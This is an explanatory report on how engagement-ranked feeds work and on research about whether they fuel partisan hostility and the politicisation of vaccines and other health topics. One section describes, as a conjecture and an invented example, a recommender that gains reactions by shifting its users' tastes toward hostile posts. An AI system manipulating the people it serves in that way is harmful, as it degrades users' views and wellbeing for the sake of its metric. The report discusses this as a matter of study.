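# Recommender systems, political polarisation and the politicisation of health information

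## How feeds are ranked, and what polarisation and politicisation mean

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items a person sees in a feed, a video queue or a news page. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and Google's phone news feed, Discover, all depend on one. Most use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching.

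For about a decade, researchers, politicians and former platform employees have argued over how feed ranking affects politics. Critics say that ranking for engagement favours hostile and partisan posts, and so makes supporters of rival parties dislike each other more. Sceptics answer that people seek out such material themselves, that party leaders and news organisations produce it, and that feeds add little. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Democrats and Republicans in the United States took largely opposite sides on masks, school closures and later vaccines, and critics and sceptics also disagree about how much feeds contributed to that split.

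### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of the code behind For You, the default page in its app. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses the version of the code released in August 2026 to follow a single request through the system.

When a user opens the app, the platform first runs a fast, rough search for candidate posts, because it can't score every post for every user in the second or so that people will wait. This search narrows the supply to a few thousand posts on X, or a few hundred on some other platforms. X draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts that a machine-learning model selects as promising for that user from accounts they don't follow.

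A second, slower model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of many possible actions on each candidate post. On X, it makes about sixty estimates per post, including the likelihood of likes, replies, reposts, copied links, muting, blocking and reporting, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most platforms share the same basic logic. They predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Whom a person follows and where they live both inform the prediction, but past behaviour matters most because there is so much of it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

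Recommender systems are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are recommended, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Across millions of people, the errors matter much less, and the system becomes good at finding what a large crowd or a small niche will react to.

The platform next turns the separate estimates into one number:

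$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid u, i) \times w_a$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the item, and *a* runs over the possible actions. *P* is the probability that this user will take that action on this item, which the model learns to predict from data. *w* is the weight that people at the company choose for the action. Facebook's version, as Narayanan reconstructed it, also multiplied the sum by a measure of how close the user is to the poster.

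In X's August code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. JOPR explains that these weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, and that the formula doesn't count the likes and reports the post has already received. Users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny, and they need a large weight to affect the result.

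X then adjusts the summed scores. It keeps the full score for an author's top post in the batch but only 62.5% for the next one, so that one prolific account cannot fill the page. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The 50 highest-scoring posts then go through filters that remove rule-breaking or suspect material, with stricter tests for accounts the user doesn't follow, and about 35 reach the screen.

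### Two posts about vaccines

Suppose a recommender is choosing which of two posts to put at the top of someone's feed. A local clinic has posted its vaccination hours, and a politician has posted an attack on a rule that requires the vaccine. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Clinic's post | Politician's post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
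| Predicted chance of a reshare | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Score if every action has weight 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Score if a like has weight 1, a reply or reshare weight 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, the clinic comes first because many people will like a useful notice but few have anything to say about it. The politician moves ahead once replies and reshares count more than twice as much as likes, even if the posts and the reader stay the same. When they count ten times as much, the politician's score is double the clinic's. A ratio of ten is realistic for replies, since X's August code weighted a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like. In 2018, Facebook used a ratio of up to thirty to one for reshares.

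Weights can also be negative, which lowers a post's score. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this reader will mark the politician's post as "not interested", no chance that they will mark the clinic's post that way, and a weight of −40 on that action. The politician's score falls from 0.64 to 0.24, and the clinic's post ranks first again. For a reader who loves the politician, the probabilities would differ, and the order might too.

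The formula has no term for whether a post is true, useful or hostile. Hostility raises a post's rank only if it makes a reaction with a large positive weight more likely, and researchers have to measure how often that happens. Feeds can also be ranked in other ways, such as bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

### Social feeds, video queues and news pages

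Platforms differ most in where the candidates come from and which reactions count. Facebook long drew mainly on friends and pages the user followed, and scored likes, comments and reshares. On YouTube any video can be a candidate, and the main quantity is expected watch time, so a video the user would not click on scores zero however long it is. TikTok combines likes, comments and play time, and treats watching to the end as a strong signal. Google Discover assembles news and other articles without using a social network. More broadly, Narayanan argues that platforms have been moving from showing people what their contacts post or reshare to showing them whatever a model predicts they will engage with, whoever posted it.

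Ranked feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting what will interest the user. This rule is simple but not neutral, because accounts that post more often take up more of the feed. It also leaves people with more posts than they can read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

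According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which averages surveys from 48 countries and territories, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks. This is more than get it from television (52%) or from news organisations' own sites and apps (51%), for the first time. Facebook leads with 43%, followed by YouTube at 34%, Instagram at 26% and TikTok at 20%. Social media and video networks are the main source of news for 30% of people, up from 22% five years earlier. Among those aged 18 to 24, 52% name social media, video networks or AI chatbots as their main source.

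The change is due more to declining use of the alternatives than to a rapid rise in the use of feeds. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) compares the figures with those for 2021, when social and video networks already stood at 56% and the two older sources at 64% and 63%. Much of what people see on the networks still comes from established news outlets. Feeds could matter most for the 12% who get news nowhere else, twice the share in 2020. The Reuters Institute describes many of them as withdrawing from news and coming across it occasionally while doing something else online. None of these figures separates the stories a recommender picked from those that came from an outlet the person had chosen to follow.

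### What X and Meta disclose

Twitter (now X) first published ranking code in 2023. The formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, and the company had updated the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* appeared. X published newer code in January 2026, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* objected that it lacked information about the training data and the final model. The release of 13 August 2026 went much further. It contained the working weights and the filtering rules, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for the Russian site SecurityLab. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in a TechCrunch interview that outsiders can run parts of the system themselves, including the ranker (excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*).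 X also began to let frequent posters download a file showing whether its systems have labelled their account or posts.

Descriptions of X's ranking go out of date quickly. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code, the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026, when the weight of a like was 0.708. X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies do not count towards such a post's rank, but Mick could not confirm that this is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. In October, Elon Musk, X's owner, said that the company was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). An experiment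 on X from 2023 or 2024 therefore tested a different ranking from today's.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, discloses less and describes its ranking in general terms. Facebook reaches more people with news than any other platform, but the weights in its formula became public only because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. Few of the documents Narayanan could draw on date from after the first half of 2020, so little is publicly known about the weights Facebook used later in the pandemic.

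### Dislike, disagreement and how to measure them

The research literature has at least twelve definitions of "polarisation", according to a count cited in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024). Two of them are relevant to this report.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Issue polarisation is the distance between the policy opinions of opposing partisans. Either can be high while the other is low. Two neighbours may want nearly the same tax rate and vaccination schedule and still despise each other's party. Most worry about feeds concerns affective polarisation, since disagreement over policy is a normal part of democracy. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, link affective polarisation to intolerance,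 lower social trust and difficulty compromising. They also acknowledge that other scholars find little connection between it and support for political violence or undemocratic conduct.

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. The gap can narrow because the person warms to opponents or because they cool towards their own side, and its size alone does not show which happened.

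In the United States the average gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, according to Stray and colleagues. Any effect of a feed should be judged against that rate. A ranking change that moved the gap by 3 degrees would equal about five years of the national trend, and a change of 0.1 degrees would equal two months.

Many studies report their results in standard deviations instead. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it allows comparison between surveys that used different scales. The choice of unit affects how large a result seems. When Stray and colleagues tried alternative rankings during the 2024 US election, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that is enough to move a person from the middle of the population to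 about the 51st percentile, which seems tiny. The thermometer gap, one part of that index, fell by about 1.5 degrees, which seems more substantial because it equals two and a half years of the trend. This comparison only gives a sense of size. It does not show that feeds produced the trend, which includes years before ranked feeds existed.

### When a health question becomes a party question

Health information becomes politicised when politicians start to present a health question and people start to judge it by party loyalty. In news coverage, politicians take a larger part in stories that might otherwise have relied mostly on doctors and scientists. Among the public, people's answers to a medical question, such as whether a vaccine prevents severe illness, depend on which party they support.

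Party cues usually link polarisation and politicisation. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media about which position its supporters should take. Few people can check the evidence on a new vaccine themselves, so relying on someone they trust is reasonable. This becomes a problem when the trusted person is a politician and the two parties send opposite signals.

Politicisation differs from misinformation. A false claim about a miracle cure may circulate among supporters of every party without being politicised, and a politician can turn an accurate statement about vaccine safety into a sign of party loyalty. Politicisation also differs from ordinary argument about health policy. Whether the state should require a vaccine is a question of values as well as medicine, and parties can legitimately fight over it. The concern is that this fight also comes to influence what people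 believe the vaccine does.

### How a ranking rule could end in a partisan health dispute

The case against engagement-based ranking depends on a chain of cause and effect, and it can fail at any link.

For a feed to polarise people, its ranking must show them more hostile or partisan material than they would otherwise have seen. Researchers say a feed amplifies a kind of content when it shows that content more often than a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed, would. The same feed can amplify political posts compared with one baseline and reduce them compared with another. Studies called audits measure what a recommender shows without testing how it affects people, so they can settle only whether ranking changes exposure.

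Exposure then has to change attitudes. People may scroll past an insult aimed at the other party, or enjoy it and feel the same as before. To find out whether attitudes change, researchers have to run an experiment in which they give some people a different feed and later ask everyone the same questions. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, because people whose feeds stay the same still talk to, read and react to people whose feeds changed.

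Ranking also changes what gets produced, because publishers, politicians and other posters make more of whatever it rewards. This is called the supply effect, and it has happened outside politics. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders used misleading and sexualised thumbnails to get clicks until YouTube switched to watch time. If politicians similarly learn that attacks spread further than announcements, political material gets worse for everyone, including people who use a chronological feed or no feed at all. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users cannot detect this effect.

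Narayanan observes that platforms apply the same optimisation to health information as to entertainment and political speech. He imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because she does not look the part, then lingers on an angry video that the user later regrets watching. The model uses each swipe to predict what to show next. On this account, a vaccine becomes a partisan subject in the feed because partisan posts about it get more reactions than posts about clinic hours.

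Sceptics can accept nearly every observation in that story and reverse the direction of cause. In their account, party leaders take opposite positions on a vaccine, television reports them, supporters look for arguments on their own side, and the recommender responds to an interest they already had. Both accounts predict an angry post at the top of a feed. Narayanan considers the choice between blaming users and blaming algorithms a false one, because algorithms base their predictions on what users do, and users react to what they are shown. That is probably right as a description of how platforms work. But ranking weights, unlike users or party leaders, are something a company can change next week, so researchers still need to measure how much hostility, and how much partisan division over health, would disappear if it changed them.

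## The case that ranking for engagement drives people apart

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, said in a written statement for a US Senate hearing that the company's products "stoke division" (*Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She blamed engagement-based ranking, which she had worked on for much of her career. According to a CNN transcript (2021), she rejected Facebook's response that artificial intelligence would catch the harmful posts such ranking promotes.

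Others have reached similar conclusions in different ways. Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University, studies what people share. Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook researcher, draw on leaked platform experiments and the experience of people who mediate violent conflicts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell treats recommenders as examples of machines that efficiently pursue the wrong goal.

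Stray and Iyer don't claim that social media is the main cause of conflict. They also doubt that "filter bubbles", feeds that show people only their own side, explain much. Their concern is how hostile political posts are, whichever side they come from. The argument has four steps:

1. People's reactions are a poor guide to what they value.
2. Hostile posts, especially about political opponents, draw more reactions than other posts.
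3. A recommender that learns from reactions therefore shows more hostile posts, and publishers and politicians produce more of them.
4. People who see more hostility come to dislike the other side more.

### What people look at and what they want

In *The Funhouse Mirror*, Van Bavel told the Sustainable Media Center that hostile posts are like car crashes, which drivers slow down to look at but don't want more of. In a national survey, his team found a wide gap between what Americans see going viral and what they would like to see. In *Psychology of virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel call this the "paradox of virality", meaning that widely shared content is often not widely liked.

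Surveys are weak evidence here, since people may report preferences they don't act on. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured preferences in money instead. They showed 4,120 people posts that varied in toxicity, meaning how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable readers would find them. They recorded who clicked through to the comments and asked how much each person would want to be paid to read similar posts again.

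People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They asked for no extra money to read a post that was merely profane, and they found it more entertaining than the clean version. So clicks probably overstate the value of some hostile posts, but a recommender that buried all rude posts would also bury some that people enjoy.

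### Which posts draw reactions

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news organisations and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that referred to the author's own political side or to the opposing one, using lists of politicians' names and of labels such as "leftist" and "right-wing", and also counted emotional words. They estimated how shares changed with each extra word of these kinds, adjusting for the account's follower count and for links, photos and videos.

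| Each additional word that... | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| refers to the opposing side | +67% |
| refers to the author's own side | +5% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| expresses negative emotion | +14% |
| combines moral judgement with emotion | +10% |
| expresses positive emotion | −5% |

Politicians gained more from each mention of opponents (99%) than news organisations did (41%). Each mention was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions.

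These figures have two weaknesses. The word lists detect any mention of opponents, even one that isn't an attack. For example, one of the most shared posts from liberal media only announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. The share counts also come from feeds that were already ranked. If Facebook showed posts about opponents to more people, those posts would collect more shares even if readers had no particular preference for them. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that they could not tell how much the ranking contributed.

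Hostile posts do not always attract the most engagement. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, an analysis of 62,118 Facebook posts by US politicians and partisan media, found that expressions of solidarity with one's own side can also attract engagement.

An older line of research concerns moral-emotional words, such as "shameful", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, found that each such word in a political tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages, using a method fixed in advance, and found 15%. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages,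 the estimate fell to 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%.

A statistically significant correlation is easy to find in data of this size. Bownds (2022), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, quotes a deliberately absurd test by Burton and colleagues, who counted the letters X, Y and Z in tweets. In four of six datasets, including one about COVID-19, tweets with more of these letters spread further.

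The size of the effect also depends heavily on how researchers identify moral language. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed nine datasets with a language model instead of a word list. Moral language predicted more retweets in seven of them, so the direction of the association seems secure. In the COVID-19 tweets, the estimated multiplier on retweets was 1.15 with the word list and 3.35 with the model. The model agreed with human coders only slightly more often than word lists did (72% against 68–70%), so the size of the association seems uncertain.

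Experiments give firmer evidence about cause. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, found that moral-emotional language itself affects whether people intend to share a message. They also found that partisans who share such messages seem more loyal to their own side, which may motivate the sharing. To people on the other side, they seem less open-minded and less worth talking to.

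### What happened when toxic posts disappeared

In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a field experiment in which 742 people installed a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid anything that an algorithm predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic. The hidden content was about 7% of what the platforms offered, and hiding it cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

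Over the next six weeks, the treated group spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. Their time on Twitter did not clearly change. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The treated group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites such as Reddit, so a platform that cleans up its content when others don't may lose some of its users' time to competitors.

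Treated users opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, but the experiment found no strong evidence that they liked, posted or retweeted less. Toxic posts seem to hold people's attention without winning their approval. A recommender that gave weight to clicks and viewing time would therefore favour such posts, while one that counted only likes might not.

Toxicity also differs from partisan hostility, since an insult about football counts as toxic and a politely worded smear of the opposing party may not. The experiment shows that hostility in general can be good for business, but it doesn't establish this for hostility towards political opponents, which is what the argument is about.

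### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented example of a company changing what its ranking rewards began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would aim to encourage "meaningful social interactions" rather than help people find relevant content (Fortune, 2018). He said this would be better for users' well-being. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

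Under the new point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

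BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. But Facebook's own data scientists largely agreed with him. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The parties may have been blaming the algorithm for their own choices, and Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence. Still, the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and their accounts are some of the most direct evidence of a supply effect. Only surveys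 can show whether the wider public's attitudes changed too.

Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The Cato Institute objected that "love" had the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". But "angry" was generally the most common of the six reactions on the news and congressional pages that Rathje and colleagues studied, so the same weight could promote anger in politics even if it promoted affection among friends.

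Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Other fixes seemed more likely to reduce engagement. Staff wanted to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health posts in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". Haugen said employees' bonuses depended on the same measure, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*.

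A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before the platform existed. This is a good reply to the claim that feeds created polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that Facebook had rewarded the people who made it worse.

### From hostile posts to hostile feelings

The argument is weakest where it moves from what people see to how they feel. Van Bavel's explanation starts from the fact that about 10% of accounts in the United States produce 97% of political posts, and that these accounts tend to be at the extremes. A user who takes them as typical will think the other party is more hostile than it is, and may come to dislike it in return. In laboratory studies, psychologists can reliably turn people against another group by frightening them or making the groups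 compete.

The browser experiment gives some support from real feeds. When the extension hid toxic posts, people's own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. But people who see fewer insults have fewer to answer, so they may write more politely without feeling any differently. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report no measure of feelings towards parties. A closing survey found no significant change in well-being, though only about half the participants answered it.

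Stray and Iyer think that experiments on individual users miss much of the harm because they can't capture the supply effect or what people pass on offline. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that hate speech from Facebook reached fighters without internet access because other people passed it on. Stray and Iyer's view is plausible, but it makes the case against engagement ranking harder to refute, since supporters can explain away any experiment in which changing people's feeds doesn't change their attitudes. Supporters therefore need evidence about whole societies.

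### Could a recommender gain by changing its users?

So far the argument has taken people's tastes as given. Russell and others make a further claim: a recommender that optimises over a long period may do better by changing those tastes. Such a system would choose posts to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, i_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, i_t)$$

*s* stands for the user's tastes at time *t*, *i* for the post shown, and *r* for the reaction it gets. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later reactions. The function *f* describes how seeing a post changes the user's tastes. Because tastes affect every later reaction, a post can be worth showing for the way it changes them, even if it gets little reaction today.

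As an invented example, suppose a user reacts to 10% of calm posts and 8% of hostile ones, but would react to 20% of hostile posts after seeing ten of them. A recommender that always shows the post most likely to get an immediate reaction would show 100 calm posts and get 10 reactions on average. One that plans ahead and counts later reactions in full would show 100 hostile posts and get an average of 18.8 reactions, 0.8 from the first ten posts and 18 from the rest. A recommender can do this without being designed to make users angry, if its goal counts future reactions and it has a way to learn that users' tastes can change.

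X's published formula scores posts one at a time by their predicted reactions, so it does not plan in this way. A company could still produce the same result if it tested several rankings for months and kept the one that held users longest.

Tastes could also shift without any planning. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) simulated a network like Twitter, with settings estimated from French political tweets. The simulated users stopped more often at negative posts, preferred to share opinions close to their own, and changed their opinions a little after sharing. When a recommender ranked posts by how likely a user was to share them, some versions overexposed users to negative content by up to 300%, and opinions grew further apart than under a chronological feed. The most toxic users were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% as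 in the whole population.

Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that ranking purely for engagement "necessarily" has these effects. Their simulation supports this only for people who follow its rules, and whether real people's opinions change this way is the point in dispute.

Evidence from real platforms is thin, and the claim that a deployed recommender has profited by making its users more partisan remains a conjecture. In the browser experiment, an extension hid toxic posts from the treated group, but after six weeks the recommenders were still offering that group as much toxicity as they offered the control group. Participants did about 40% of their Facebook and Twitter browsing on devices without the extension, so the platforms may have kept receiving the old signals. Even so, we would expect a different result if feeds quickly adjusted to each person's appetite for hostility.

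### When the subject is health

The argument also applies to health. Once Democrats and Republicans disagree about a medical question, a post about it can attack the other party. Rathje and colleagues' examples of popular posts include two such attacks from the pandemic. A liberal news outlet tweeted that Vice-President Mike Pence had lied about COVID-19 cases in Oklahoma, and a Republican in Congress warned on Facebook that a Democratic bill would hinder the development of a vaccine. Each post was shared about ten thousand times.

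If the average increase of 67% per word held for health posts, a post that referred to opponents twice would get about 2.8 times as many shares as a similar post without those references. A clinic announcing its vaccination hours couldn't compete with that unless it referred to opponents too. Similarly, Facebook's staff found in 2018 that posts with many "angry" reactions were more likely to contain health misinformation and anti-vaccine material, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

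Partisan posts have this advantage only after someone has made the question partisan. A person seeking reactions online could do that, but so could a television host or a president at a press conference, without a recommender's help.

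## The case that users, party leaders and news media matter more than feeds

Some researchers accept that feeds carry many hostile posts but doubt that feeds are why partisans dislike each other. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and rejected three common beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of false and extreme material, that algorithms are the main reason people see it, and that social media is a primary cause of broader problems such as polarisation. They argue that a small number of people seek out such material, while politicians and journalists spread false claims to much larger audiences.

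People who hold this view differ over how much blame the platforms deserve. Budak and colleagues think platforms almost certainly do some harm, and want to hold them accountable for what the heaviest consumers of extreme material see. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, the philosopher Dan Williams is fairly confident that social media isn't the main reason Americans struggle to agree on facts, but thinks it may make existing problems worse.

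In 2023, academics working with Meta reported that changing people's feeds during the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause" affective polarisation, though few critics claim that those features act alone. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who helped run the experiments, concluded only that some proposed remedies may be less promising than people had hoped, according to Just Security. Clegg's conclusion also may not hold for other platforms. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026) that X's ranked feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction.

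### How much extreme material people see

Content can reach many people and still be a small share of what they see. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues collected similar figures for other material. Around that election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. Far-left and far-right sources together accounted for less than 0.5% of YouTube viewing time from 2016 to 2019. Fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet once television was included. Yet Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

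Most of these studies rate whole websites rather than individual articles, and few can observe what people see inside phone apps. But much of the case against feeds relies on counts of shares, which are also biased because what people share in public differs from what they read in private. Fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

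Averages can also hide a heavily exposed minority. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels, nearly 60 times as much per person as everyone else. Andrew Guess, a Princeton political scientist who also worked on the Meta experiments, told the Niskanen Center that even 5% of a platform with more than 200 million users is a lot of people. Budak and colleagues agree that the risk is greatest in this group, and cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. Low average exposure is good evidence that feeds have not misled the public at large, but it doesn't rule out that they have helped to radicalise millions.

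The argument has a bigger problem with polarisation. Budak and colleagues' review covers false and extremist material and explicitly excludes content that is merely divisive. A senator's attack on the other party would usually count as neither false nor extremist, yet Rathje and colleagues found that people shared posts about political opponents most. Guess partly answers this with data from 2020, when political content of any kind made up only about 13% or 14% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and political news about 6%. A typical user therefore can't have seen much partisan hostility there, though a little may be enough to affect some people.

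### What people choose for themselves

In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research and one of Budak's co-authors, said it was "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites. In the research that he and Budak reviewed, 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. People who watched those channels were more likely to have already expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment, and many subscribed or followed links from fringe sites. Williams quotes Sacha Altay, who studies misinformation, as saying that people don't fall into rabbit holes but "jump in and dig". When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, people consumed about as much fringe material as before, on similar sites.

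The 0.4% figure dates from 2020, after YouTube had responded to criticism of its recommendations. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have been worse before then.

Researchers need to know both what people were offered and what they picked to separate choice from recommendation. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to*, measured both. During the US elections of 2018 and 2020, several hundred volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which other sites they visited. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did, and compared the average scores for strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

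| Difference between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

These figures come from the 2022 preprint by Robertson and colleagues, which had slightly larger samples. The 2020 difference in all the sites people visited is about the same as the distance between Fox News and the more right-wing Breitbart. The difference in what Google showed them was less than a third of that, and it mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, other personal characteristics and search terms. Visits to unreliable sites were again concentrated, with about 12% of participants making 90% of them.

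This is strong evidence against a partisan bubble in Google Search, but search differs from a feed. People search for what they want, and Google barely personalises the results by party. Christo Wilson, a co-author, said his group had looked for such personalisation since 2013 and never found it (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan ‘filter bubble’*). A feed that learns from each click could behave differently. The "choices" in the table's last row may also include some visits that began with a link in a Facebook or Twitter feed.

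The political scientist Henry Farrell gives one explanation for why people pick one-sided news in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2024). He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi assume that people reason mainly to defend what they already believe, and so look for material that helps them do it. They imagine a world in which platforms never adopted engagement algorithms after about 2012, and think people might have become about as divided in their beliefs anyway, for example over whether Donald Trump won the 2020 election. This is a thought experiment, and its result depends on how easily people could find material supporting their beliefs without a recommender.

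### Polarisation before feeds, and without them

In 1978, the average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 degrees warmer than the other on the feeling thermometer. By 2020 the gap was 56.3 degrees. It began to widen well before Facebook launched in 2004. Williams traces the change to the 1960s, when Democrats embraced civil rights and Republicans courted white voters who opposed integration. Race, religion and geography gradually aligned with party. In 1987 the government dropped a rule requiring broadcasters to treat controversial subjects in a balanced way, and conservative talk radio and partisan cable channels followed.

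Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, combined nine measures of polarisation into an index and compared age groups. From 1996 to 2012, the index rose by 0.38 points among Americans over 75 and by 0.18 among adults as a whole. In 2012, fewer than 20% of the over-75s used social media, compared with 80% of people aged 18 to 39. If feeds were the main cause, polarisation should have risen most among the young.

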